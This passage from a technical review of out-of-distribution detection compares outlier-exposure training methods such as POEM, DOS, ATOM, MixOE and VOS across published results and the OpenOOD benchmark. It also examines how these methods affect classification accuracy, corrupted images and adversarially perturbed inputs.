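### POEM on four pools

POEM offers the best chance to see when boundary outliers help, because several groups have compared it with random outliers trained with the same energy loss. The most recent results come from Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Each row below compares results within one paper, and the figures are mean FPR95 on far-OOD sets:

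| ID data | Pool | Paper | Random | POEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | Ming and colleagues | 4.62% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Shen and colleagues | 18.15% | 17.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | Ming and colleagues | 19.25% | 15.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | Jiang and colleagues | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TI-300K | Jiang and colleagues | 37.7% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | Shen and colleagues | 66.94% | 67.81% |

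POEM clearly beats random selection in all three comparisons that draw outliers from ImageNet-RC, but in none of the others. With Tiny ImageNet, the difference of 0.3 points is smaller than POEM's standard deviation of 0.8. A small pool could explain the lack of a clear gain with TI-300K and Tiny ImageNet, but not with ImageNet-21K, which is far larger than ImageNet-RC.

Training time may be part of the answer. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 but only four on ImageNet-1K. POEM updates its boundary once per epoch, so these short runs allowed few updates. However, Jiang and colleagues trained their networks for 100 epochs with both pools, so short training can't explain the poor result on TI-300K.

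Blending outliers with ID images, as MixOE does, has a similarly mixed record. Shen and colleagues found that MixOE performs about as well as ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (13.57% against 13.76%) but has a higher FPR95 on ImageNet-1K (70.12% against 61.94%). These are far-OOD averages, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed MixOE to detect unseen classes that resemble the known ones.

### From near outliers to far images, and the reverse

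Training on near outliers can improve detection of far images. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment, the generated outliers raised AUROC on house numbers by about six points for both networks, and CIFAR-10 outliers raised it by two to three. Training on house numbers also improved detection of near-OOD images, but the effect was weaker on real ones. It raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 1.0 point for the ResNet-50 and 2.4 for the Wide-ResNet. This asymmetry would fit the idea that nearby outliers set a boundary that also excludes distant images. But house numbers are a very narrow kind of outlier, so a broad set of far outliers might transfer better.

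Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers with natural photographs from the web as outliers. The classifier then detected emojis and photographs of street letters, even though letters look much more like house numbers than the outliers do. Mean FPR95 fell from 6.3% to 0.1%, but the task was fairly easy even without outliers.

Selecting the hardest outliers can also harm far-OOD detection. In the test with ten ImageNet classes, the pool of 990 other classes contains many animals and objects related to the known ones, so the hardest outliers are probably near-distribution ones as well. All four test sets are far-OOD. With the same reject-class loss, Jiang and colleagues found these FPR95 values:

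| Test set | Random | NTOM | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 29.1% | 61.8% | 22.8% |
| SUN (scenes) | 30.5% | 45.4% | 24.0% |
| Places | 30.4% | 43.9% | 25.3% |
| Textures | 24.0% | 59.1% | 10.8% |

NTOM more than doubles the error on iNaturalist and Textures. Its mean error of 52.6% is also far above the 31.4% of ReAct, which uses no outliers. The mean AUROC drops only from 95.8% to 94.6%, so most OOD images still rank above most ID images, but many more of them are accepted as ID at the 95% threshold. DOS also selects hard outliers but improves on random selection for every test set, so hard outliers do no harm here when they come from many clusters.

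Starting from a stronger network makes these differences smaller in percentage points. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test by fine-tuning CLIP, a network already trained on captioned web images. Mean FPR95 was 5.7% for random outliers, 7.4% for NTOM and 3.4% for DOS. DOS's relative advantage over random selection grew from 27% fewer errors to 40% fewer. Random outliers with the uniform target reached 4.1%, so the choice of loss mattered about as much as the choice of outliers.

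Results from Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, show how the benefit of outliers depends on the test set. They made near-OOD tasks by splitting a dataset's classes in half, and used house numbers as far-OOD images. They also tried the most favourable outliers possible: an unlabelled collection in which half the images show the very classes that the detector will face. The other half are ID images. The table gives AUROC:

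| ID data | OOD data | Ensemble, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Binary classifier, unlabelled mix | ERD, unlabelled mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 84% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 SVHN classes | Other 5 | 92% | 85% | 81% | 95% |
| 5 CIFAR-10 classes | Other 5 | 80% | 82% | 85% | 89% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Other 50 | 78% | 74% | 66% | 81% |

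Ordinary outlier exposure does worse than the ensemble on two of the three near-OOD tasks. The ensemble averages several networks, so it is a stronger baseline than a single network trained without outliers. The binary classifier, which learns to separate the labelled training data from the unlabelled mix, detects house numbers perfectly but scores only 66% on CIFAR-100. Training on outliers from the test classes is therefore not enough for good detection when the mix also contains ID images that look similar to them.

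ERD, the method of Țifrea and colleagues, deals with this by fine-tuning an ensemble of networks on the training data and the mix. For each network, the whole mix gets a different arbitrary class label. Training stops early, before the networks learn the wrong labels on the ID images in the mix. The networks then agree on ID images and disagree on the new classes, and the amount of disagreement is the detection score. ERD has the highest AUROC of the four on every near-OOD task, partly because it had access to the test classes, which outlier exposure did not.

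### Outliers from the same source as the training data

Shen and colleagues tested outliers that come from the same dataset as the ID data. They used 100 classes of ImageNet-1K as ID data and 800 others as outliers, so the two sets should differ mainly in which objects they show. They compared ordinary outlier exposure with their method, RecOE, on their far-OOD test sets for ImageNet.

RecOE learns two low-dimensional subspaces of the feature space, one that reproduces ID features well and one that reproduces outlier features well. If $E_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $E_{\text{aux}}(x)$ are the squared errors left after projecting the features of x onto each subspace, the score is

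$$S(x) = E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$$

and a low value means OOD. The method depends on the outliers more directly than a uniform target does, because test images have to resemble the outliers in some respect to fit the second subspace. The results below include the main ImageNet-1K experiment, whose outliers came from ImageNet-21K:

| ID data | Outliers | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
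| 1,000 ImageNet classes | ImageNet-21K | Outlier exposure | 61.94% | 81.58% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | ImageNet-21K | RecOE | 36.32% | 91.06% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 800 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 69.17% | 85.78% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 800 ImageNet classes | RecOE | 63.57% | 80.78% |

In the same-source test, RecOE has a better FPR95 than outlier exposure but a worse AUROC. This can happen because FPR95 describes one threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, RecOE wrongly accepts 5.6 percentage points fewer OOD images. The two measures together imply that at stricter thresholds RecOE accepts 15% to 17% of OOD images on average, compared with 10% to 11% for outlier exposure. RecOE must therefore give some OOD images strongly in-distribution scores. Which method is preferable depends on how many ID images a user can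 tolerate rejecting.

Shen and colleagues conclude that RecOE does not rely only on a diverse pool like ImageNet-21K. The results only partly support this, since its FPR95 advantage shrinks from 25.6 points to 5.6 and its AUROC goes from better to worse than the comparison. But the number of ID classes changes along with the outliers, so the pool may not explain the whole decline.

Earlier work shows that outliers from a related source can be very effective. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes come from ImageNet, with outliers from about 22,000 ImageNet categories after removing the images of ImageNet-1K. Mean FPR95 fell from 66.3% to 14.0%, and AUROC rose from 64.9% to 92.2%, a larger improvement than on either CIFAR dataset. Their outlier pool was far more varied than the 800 outlier classes of the 2026 test.

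In experiments with text, Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they made the outliers' format more like that of the ID data. For a character-level language model, they converted the outlier text to lower case and removed characters that didn't appear in the training data. They suggest that a network can otherwise recognise outliers by these details without learning about their content. Matching the source of the images could help a classifier for the same reason. The 2026 experiment can't show whether it does, because both methods use the same outliers. One could test this by training the 100-class network once without outliers and once with outliers from equally many classes of photographs in an unrelated collection.

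## Independent benchmarks and studies in applications

Most of the results so far come from researchers who were proposing one of the methods they compared. They chose the test sets and the outlier pool, and they had more reason to tune their own method than the others. Results for the baseline vary even between papers that use the same ID data, outlier pool and test sets. In a neutral rerun, researchers with no new method to promote choose the settings and train every method on the same data with the same architecture.

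### How OpenOOD compares detectors

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran the largest comparison of this kind, with about 40 methods. They had reviewed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets. For the three smaller benchmarks they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, three times per method, although some methods kept their own published settings. All methods that need real outliers use the same ones:

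| ID data | Training outliers | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | The other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

These test sets differ from those in most papers on outlier training. Each benchmark includes near-OOD images, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues left out the resized LSUN images, whose obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. Most of ATOM's gain on CIFAR-100 and most of DOS's lead with the smaller pool came from resized LSUN and the similar iSUN.

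In the benchmark, "near-OOD" means different things for CIFAR and ImageNet. For CIFAR, near-OOD images resemble the training images in content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for this definition, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them.

Developers of MixOE and VOS helped create the benchmark, so it isn't entirely independent. Any bias should favour those two methods, but the results are unfavourable to both.

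A bigger limitation is that the public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), leaves out outlier mining, although it was meant to grow with the field. A June 2026 copy of the project's documentation, GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, lists only four methods that train on real outliers: outlier exposure, MixOE, MCD and UDG. The benchmark therefore can't show whether ATOM, POEM or DOS works.

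### Boundary methods against ordinary outlier exposure

*OpenOOD v1.5* gives these AUROC values. The first three rows apply different scores to the same normally trained networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03% | 90.73% | 80.27% | 77.76% | 83.34% | 90.13% |
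| Energy score | 87.58% | 91.21% | 80.91% | 79.77% | 82.50% | 90.86% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 90.64% | 92.96% | 80.18% | 82.40% | 81.57% | 93.16% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82% | 96.00% | 88.30% | 81.41% | 84.84% | 89.02% |
| MixOE | 88.73% | 91.93% | 80.95% | 76.40% | 82.62% | 88.27% |
| VOS | 87.70% | 90.83% | 80.93% | 81.32% | 82.51% | 91.00% |
| NPOS | 89.78% | 94.07% | 78.35% | 82.29% | 79.40% | 94.49% |

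The ID accuracies differ much less. NPOS has none, because it trains without a final classification layer:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.06% | 77.25% | 86.37% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.63% | 76.84% | 85.82% |
| MixOE | 94.55% | 75.13% | 85.71% |
| VOS | 94.31% | 77.20% | 86.23% |

Ordinary outlier exposure has a higher near-OOD AUROC than MixOE, VOS and NPOS on all three datasets, even though boundary outliers should help most with near-OOD images.

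MixOE, which blends outliers with ID images, also does worse than outlier exposure on every far-OOD average. Both methods start from the same outliers, so the difference comes from the blending and the targets that go with it. MixOE doesn't reliably beat normal training. On ImageNet-200 it does worse than RegMixup, which blends pairs of ID images and uses no outliers. RegMixup reaches 84.13% on near-OOD images and 90.81% on far-OOD images. None of the three datasets is the kind of fine-grained task MixOE was designed for.

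VOS draws synthetic outliers from the tails of each class's features and trains on the energy score, so comparing it with the energy row shows what the outliers add. The two differ by less than 0.4 points on five of the six averages, and VOS is 1.6 points better on the sixth, so its synthetic outliers change very little. The original evaluation was more favourable. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes VOS as competitive on CIFAR-10. For an object detector, it reports an AUROC of 88.70% with VOS and 90.18% with real outliers, a gap of 1.5 points. In the benchmark, the gap between VOS and real outliers is 7 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD images.

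Whether NPOS, which finds synthetic outliers by rejection sampling, appears to improve detection depends on the control. NPOS scores images by feature distance. Compared with a normally trained network using the same kind of score, it is 0.9 to 2.2 points worse on near-OOD images and more than a point better on two of the three far-OOD averages, the opposite of what boundary outliers should do. But NPOS also changes the training loss, so CIDER, which also lacks a final classification layer but uses no outliers, may be the closer control. NPOS beats CIDER by 5.3 points on CIFAR-100 near-OOD images and by 3.8 on ImageNet-200 far-OOD images, but is slightly worse on three of the other four averages.

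The benchmark also indicates how much the training method matters when the outliers stay the same. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD images, scores for the four methods that use TIN-597 range from 77.07% for MCD to 88.30% for outlier exposure. Few reported gains from choosing better outliers are as large as this 11-point gap.

### Training outliers from the same source as the test images

Outlier exposure's lead on near-OOD images may be misleading. In the first version of the benchmark, some categories appeared in both the training outliers and the test sets, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. To prevent this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues built TIN-597 from the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, after removing 203 related to CIFAR. The remaining 597 classes do not overlap with any test set.

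The training outliers in TIN-597 come from ImageNet, as does Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, while both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images. A CIFAR classifier trained on these outliers could learn to flag photographs that look like ImageNet's, whatever they show. That would help it detect Tiny ImageNet images but not those from the other CIFAR dataset, although the near-OOD average counts the two test sets equally. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's result on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, and conclude that outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them.

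*RankOOD* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's FPR95 values. A normally trained CIFAR-100 classifier has an FPR95 of 58.9% on CIFAR-10 and 50.7% on Tiny ImageNet, an average of 54.8%. Outlier exposure lowers the average to 30.7%. The entire gain could come from Tiny ImageNet, which shares the outliers' source, because an FPR95 of about 2.5% there would produce that average even if the CIFAR-10 value did not change. Earlier results make this plausible. Random outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's detection of CIFAR-10 images in one study and made it worse in another.

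The ImageNet-200 benchmark avoids this problem, because the ID images and the outliers both come from ImageNet-1K and a network can't separate them by source. It also supplies a baseline without outliers, which the similar same-source test by Shen and colleagues lacked. Here outlier exposure raises near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points, compared with 6.8 on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100. *RankOOD* lists the AUROC for each test set (under the heading of Tiny ImageNet, though the averages match ImageNet-200):

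| Test set | Normal training | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 80.38% | 82.34% | 80.23% |
| NINCO (near) | 86.29% | 87.35% | 85.01% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 92.80% | 90.30% | 90.64% |
| Textures (far) | 88.36% | 87.76% | 86.80% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 89.24% | 89.01% | 87.36% |

The outliers are photographs of other ImageNet classes, so many of them should resemble the ID images. Training on them improves detection on both near-OOD sets and worsens it on all three far-OOD sets. This is consistent with near-distribution outliers helping mostly with near-OOD images, but without a second network trained on distant outliers, the results can't establish whether nearness is the reason. ImageNet-200 also differs from CIFAR in image size and number of classes, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the CIFAR gains come from a shared source.

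A stricter protocol would keep the training outliers separate from the kind of data used for testing. In a time-series benchmark, *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes training outliers from the far-OOD group when the test data are near-OOD, and vice versa. According to the paper, overlap would let a model memorize features of the test sources and inflate AUROC. Applying the same rule to images would show whether training on near outliers helps detect far-OOD images, and whether training on far outliers helps detect near-OOD ones. Because the near group often has fewer samples, the comparison would also need equal amounts of outlier data.

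### Harder outliers under the same protocol

In 2026, Wan and colleagues used the benchmark's protocol to test two methods that make outliers harder. DOE transforms them with the help of the model, and DAL searches for the worst case within a fixed distance of the outlier distribution. Wan and colleagues were promoting their own softened targets, but had no obvious stake in whether DOE and DAL beat ordinary outlier exposure. Their comparison also includes OCL, which trains on unaltered outliers with a reject class. The figures are AUROC:

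| ID data | Test images | Outlier exposure | DOE | DAL | OCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 94.82% | 94.84% | 94.42% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 96.00% | 94.67% | 91.92% | 96.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 88.30% | 86.61% | 85.97% | 88.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 81.41% | 84.30% | 82.42% | 83.67% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 84.51% | 83.23% | 85.17% | 84.21% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 88.21% | 88.24% | 88.55% | 89.78% |

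Harder outliers don't consistently improve near-OOD detection. Of the six near-OOD results for DOE and DAL, four are worse than outlier exposure's, one is the same and one is 0.7 points better. The largest gain for either method is DOE's 2.9 points on CIFAR-100 far-OOD images, and OCL gains almost as much there without altering the outliers.

The source effect might explain the near-OOD performance losses on CIFAR-100. Ordinary outlier exposure may benefit from traces that TIN-597 shares with Tiny ImageNet, and altering the outliers could remove some of those traces. Separate results for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet would test this explanation.

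The CIFAR results for outlier exposure match the benchmark's exactly, including the FPR95 values, even though the two papers describe FPR95 using opposite conventions. The AUROC comparison doesn't depend on which description is right.

Some newer methods use no outliers. *RankOOD* trains a network to rank the classes in a fixed order for each predicted class, and flags images whose ranking departs from that order. On ImageNet-200 it reaches an AUROC of 85.30% on near-OOD images and 92.14% on far-OOD images, better than outlier exposure on both. However, it trains for 300 to 500 epochs instead of 100, so part of its advantage may come from longer training. On CIFAR near-OOD images, outlier exposure is 4.6 to 7.6 points ahead, but its outliers there come from the same source as half of the test data.

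### A study of apple leaf diseases

Near-OOD detection is harder in applications, because a new disease can look much like a known one. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested detectors on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes: healthy, scab, frog-eye leaf spot, rust and powdery mildew. All the networks were ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet.

Shah used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O as training outliers. ImageNet-O is a collection of objects that classifiers trained on ImageNet confidently mistake for known classes. The images are hard outliers for an ImageNet classifier but not necessarily for a leaf classifier, and they don't resemble diseased leaves. The test sets were cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as the near-OOD set.

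| Training | Outliers | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, softmax score | None | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Normal, energy score | None | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 74.5% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | ImageNet-O | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 84.7% | 93.6% |
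| Energy loss | ImageNet-O | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 21.2% | 92.3% |
| Reject class | ImageNet-O | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 94.4% |
| WOODS | ImageNet-O mixed with unlabelled leaves | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% | 84.7% | 91.6% |

Outlier exposure doubles the AUROC on flowers compared with the softmax baseline, but that baseline is worse than chance. Replacing the softmax with a separate output for each class gives most of the same gain without any outliers, and a lower FPR95. The baseline AUROC is also uncertain, because Shah reports 41.5% in the table and 58% in the text. These add up to nearly 100%, so one of them may have the sign of the score reversed.

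Holding the score fixed gives a better estimate of what the outliers contribute. Shah also scored the flowers by their distance to the five nearest training images in feature space. The AUROC was 81% for the normally trained network and 98% after training with the energy loss, even though the outliers used in training look nothing like leaves.

The network with a reject class performs almost perfectly on all three test sets. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it requires labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and the energy loss use the same 1,600 images as known outliers. The methods differ in training, since the network with a reject class started from ImageNet weights, while the other two fine-tuned the already trained leaf classifier at a low learning rate. As in the OpenOOD results, the training method greatly changes performance even with the same outliers.

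WOODS learns from an unlabelled mixture, here about half leaves and half ImageNet-O images. It does worse than outlier exposure on every AUROC, perhaps because hidden ID images cause harm, as they do in outlier mining. The gap could also come from its different objective, which Shah found difficult to train stably.

For most of the methods, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers, although cars look far less like leaves. Resemblance to the training images therefore poorly predicts which images a detector will miss.

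None of the test sets contains leaves with an unknown disease, so a network can do well by learning to tell apple leaves from everything else. Karzanov and Detyniecki used unseen diseases as OOD images in their retinal test, but they changed the training loss along with the outliers.

Neither that test nor Shah's test varied only how near the outliers were, but the apple data would allow one that does. A researcher could hold out rust as the unknown disease and train two networks, one on outliers showing diseased leaves of other crops and the other on equally many ImageNet-O images, with the same loss, schedule and detection score for both. The photographs of other crops would have to be taken with similar cameras against similar backgrounds, or the two outlier sets would differ in source as well as in nearness.

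## Effects on accuracy, altered images and adversarial inputs

Training on outliers can also lower the classifier's accuracy on ID images and affect how the network handles images altered by accident or on purpose. Researchers have compared how outliers at different distances from the ID data affect accuracy and resistance to deliberate attacks. For accidental alterations of known objects, they have tested only outlier exposure with a broad pool of outliers.

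### Accuracy on ID images

The cleanest comparison comes from Mukhoti and colleagues, who trained the same CIFAR-100 classifiers with the same loss on three outlier sets. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100 test images:

| Outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 80.46% |
| SVHN | 78.79% | 80.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.98% | 79.70% |
| Generated near-distribution images | 78.82% | 79.92% |

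Training on any of the three outlier sets lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and the nearest set never causes the largest drop. With 10,000 test images, chance can move an accuracy near 80% by about 0.4 points, so the differences between the sets are weak evidence that one lowers accuracy more than another. Images of house numbers lower the ResNet-50's accuracy as much as images designed to resemble its training data.

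Outlier mining gives a less uniform picture. Jiang and colleagues list CIFAR-100 accuracy for each selection method, and the loss turns out to matter more than the selection:

| Selection | Loss | TI-300K | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | – | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Random | Uniform target | 74.4% | 73.7% |
| Random | Reject class | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| NTOM | Reject class | 74.6% | 74.8% |
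| DOS | Reject class | 75.5% | 74.1% |
| Random | Energy | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| POEM | Energy | 63.4% | 72.4% |

With a reject class, hard outliers lower accuracy by at most 0.8 points more than random ones, and DOS with TI-300K lowers it by slightly less than random outliers do. POEM with TI-300K lowers accuracy by 12.2 points, but random outliers with the same energy loss already lower it by 6.9, so POEM's selection accounts for only the other 5.3. With the larger ImageNet-RC pool, its selection accounts for just 0.3 points. The small pool that badly degraded POEM's detection seems to have reduced its accuracy too.

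MixOE's blends may cost a little more, since they reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy more than unaltered outliers did in the OpenOOD benchmark.

### Two targets for the same image

An outlier that lies among the ID images makes the two training losses conflict. If the outlier pool contains a photograph of a dog, the label loss trains the network to classify such images as "dog", while the outlier loss trains it to favor no class. The network can't minimize both losses on these images, so its output falls between the two targets.

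With a uniform target, the best compromise is a weighted average of the answer for ID images and an even spread over the classes, as Bitterwolf and colleagues derived. For example, suppose there are ten classes, λ = 0.5, and dogs and outliers are equally common in a region. The ID images have two thirds of the weight, so the best output is 70% for "dog" and about 3% for each other class. The network is less confident but still classifies the dogs correctly, because the even spread adds the same amount to every class and cannot change which one ranks first.

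Training on boundary outliers does, however, shrink the top class's lead over the runner-up. Suppose an image is ambiguous, with 55% of similar ID images showing cats and 45% showing dogs. If the region contains as many outliers as ID images, the best output is 40% cat and 33% dog, so the gap falls from 10 points to about 7. A real network only approximates the best output, and when the gap is smaller, a smaller error can change the predicted class.

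A reject class avoids this problem at the optimum. It takes probability from all the known classes in the same proportion, so the ratio of cat to dog probability doesn't change. This is consistent with the results of Jiang and colleagues, where random outliers from both pools reduced accuracy less with a reject class than with a uniform target. In principle, the energy loss doesn't constrain those ratios either, so the large drop in accuracy it causes must come from something else in training.

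With a uniform target, ID images hidden among the outliers should harm detection before they reduce classification accuracy, because the network's confidence on real dogs falls even where its predicted label doesn't change. In BOOD's ablation, an extreme case, outliers that still showed the training classes almost reversed the detector's ranking of ID and OOD images.

Ordinary accuracy misses part of the damage, because it ignores the detector. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured end-to-end accuracy, which counts an ID image as correct only if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly. Every detector below rejects 5% of ID images:

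| Training | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-10, end to end | CIFAR-100, labels only | CIFAR-100, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 94.39% | 91.76% | 75.05% | 73.87% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.79% | 91.86% | 75.28% | 73.74% |
| SOFL (random outliers, several reject classes) | 95.11% | 91.60% | 74.37% | 72.62% |
| ATOM | 95.20% | 91.33% | 75.06% | 72.72% |

ATOM labels CIFAR-10 images most accurately but has the worst end-to-end accuracy because of which ID images it rejects. A softmax score rejects images that the classifier is unsure about, and on CIFAR-10 the classifier would have mislabelled almost half of them anyway. ATOM would have labelled 77% of its rejected images correctly. SOFL, which uses random outliers, is in between at 70%, so the reject-class score probably causes much of the accuracy loss. The table has no row for ATOM with random outliers, which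 would show how much mining adds to the loss.

### Altered images of known classes

A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a classifier should label it rather than reject it. Outlier exposure may make the classifier more likely to reject it, because it trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on many images that differ from the training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests this with two ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10. One had normal training and the other had outlier exposure with a uniform target, and the results are averages over three runs. The test images show CIFAR-10 classes in three altered forms:

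- CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, including noise, blur, fog and compression.
- STL-9 contains photographs of the nine classes that the STL-10 collection shares with CIFAR-10.
- CINIC-10 adds ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes to CIFAR-10.

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on these datasets. That drop is far larger than any on unaltered images in the comparisons above, except those with the energy loss and TI-300K. Outlier exposure also didn't improve the network's detection of MNIST digits.

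The outliers came from TIN-597, OpenOOD's broad set of ImageNet photographs. Nobody selected them for closeness to the ID data or to a boundary, and the experiment has no second outlier set for comparison. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from outlier exposure in general, and the experiment cannot show whether boundary outliers make it larger or smaller.

Part of the loss may come from drawing the outliers from ImageNet, which is also the source of STL-10 and most of CINIC-10. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions on ImageNet photographs could also do so on ImageNet's dogs and trucks. That can't explain the result on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are all altered CIFAR photographs.

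Boundary outliers could be either more or less harmful than a broad pool of random photographs when ID images are altered. Near-distribution outliers share more features with a slightly altered image of a dog, so training the network to give them low confidence could more easily lower its confidence on that image too. But a broad pool contains more images with the odd colours, blur and grain common in corrupted images. Outliers with added pixel noise, as in DivOE, might be the most harmful for noisy ID images. Running the CIFAR-100 networks of Mukhoti and colleagues on corrupted CIFAR-100 images would test the effect directly, because the networks differ only in their outliers.

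### OOD images altered to pass as familiar

An attacker can also change an OOD image slightly so that the detector accepts it as in-distribution. The changes are too small for a person to notice, but they follow the network's gradients and so have a large effect on the detector's score. Ordinary outlier exposure gives almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that such an attack raised the FPR95 of outlier exposure from 3.66% to 99.94%.

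ATOM's adversarial training alters some of the training outliers in the same way. Chen and colleagues removed the mining and the adversarial training in turn and tested three kinds of altered OOD image. For the corrupted images, they made 75 versions of each OOD image with ordinary noise, blur and similar effects, and scored the version that looked most familiar to the detector. The figures are FPR95, counted on OOD images:

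| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, both | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-100, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, random outliers | 42.28% | 44.31% | 65.17% | 99.70% | 70.33% | 99.80% |
| Mining only (NTOM) | 30.58% | 99.90% | 99.99% | 98.17% | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Both (ATOM) | 25.26% | 20.55% | 38.89% | 93.15% | 38.72% | 93.44% |

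Outlier mining alone does not protect a detector against deliberate attacks, but adding it to adversarial training roughly halves the error. For ordinary corruptions on CIFAR-10, mining alone works better than adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, even ATOM, which combines the two, accepts nearly all the corrupted images as in-distribution.

The natural explanation is that hard outliers leave a margin around the ID data, so a small change can't carry an OOD image across the boundary. If so, harder outliers should give more protection. Chen and colleagues also tested their five choices of candidates under attack:

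| Candidates used | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 7.02% | 36.80% | 68.32% |
| From 12.5% to 37.5% of the ranking | 39.61% | 20.55% | 34.66% |
| Second-hardest quarter | 52.39% | 24.93% | 40.37% |
| Second-easiest quarter | 59.72% | 22.39% | 38.72% |
| Easiest quarter | 66.20% | 21.87% | 62.66% |
| Random sample | – | 44.31% | 70.33% |

Only the SVHN results match the prediction. On CIFAR-10, training on the easiest quarter gives about the same error under attack as training on the mined outliers, and half the error of training on a random sample, so closeness to the boundary can't explain the halved error there. These are single runs, and results under attack vary a lot. For example, doubling the weight λ lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 20.55% to 14.01%. About 85% of the remaining errors at the chosen setting come from resized LSUN and iSUN, the two test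 sets that also accounted for most of ATOM's gain on unaltered images.

As with unaltered images, the choice of outlier pool can matter more than how outliers are selected from it. ACET uses adversarial training with random outliers and a uniform target. When Chen and colleagues replaced 80 Million Tiny Images with ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool, ACET's error on attacked images fell from 74.45% to 17.10% on CIFAR-10. This was lower than ATOM's error with outliers mined from the original pool. ATOM's error also fell with ImageNet-RC, to 7.46%.

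The protection also depends on which images the attacker can change. A stronger version of the same attack raised ATOM's FPR95 only to 26.88% on CIFAR-10 and 45.11% on CIFAR-100. These attacks alter only OOD images, but an attacker could also alter ID images so that the detector rejects them. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) retested ATOM against attacks on both. Its AUROC fell from 82.7% without an attack to 24.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 91.6% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues had measured 88.94% under attack on CIFAR-10. ATOM never trains on altered ID images, which probably explains most of the drop, though the test sets and attack strength also differ between the two studies.

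### The case for outliers that are both near and diverse

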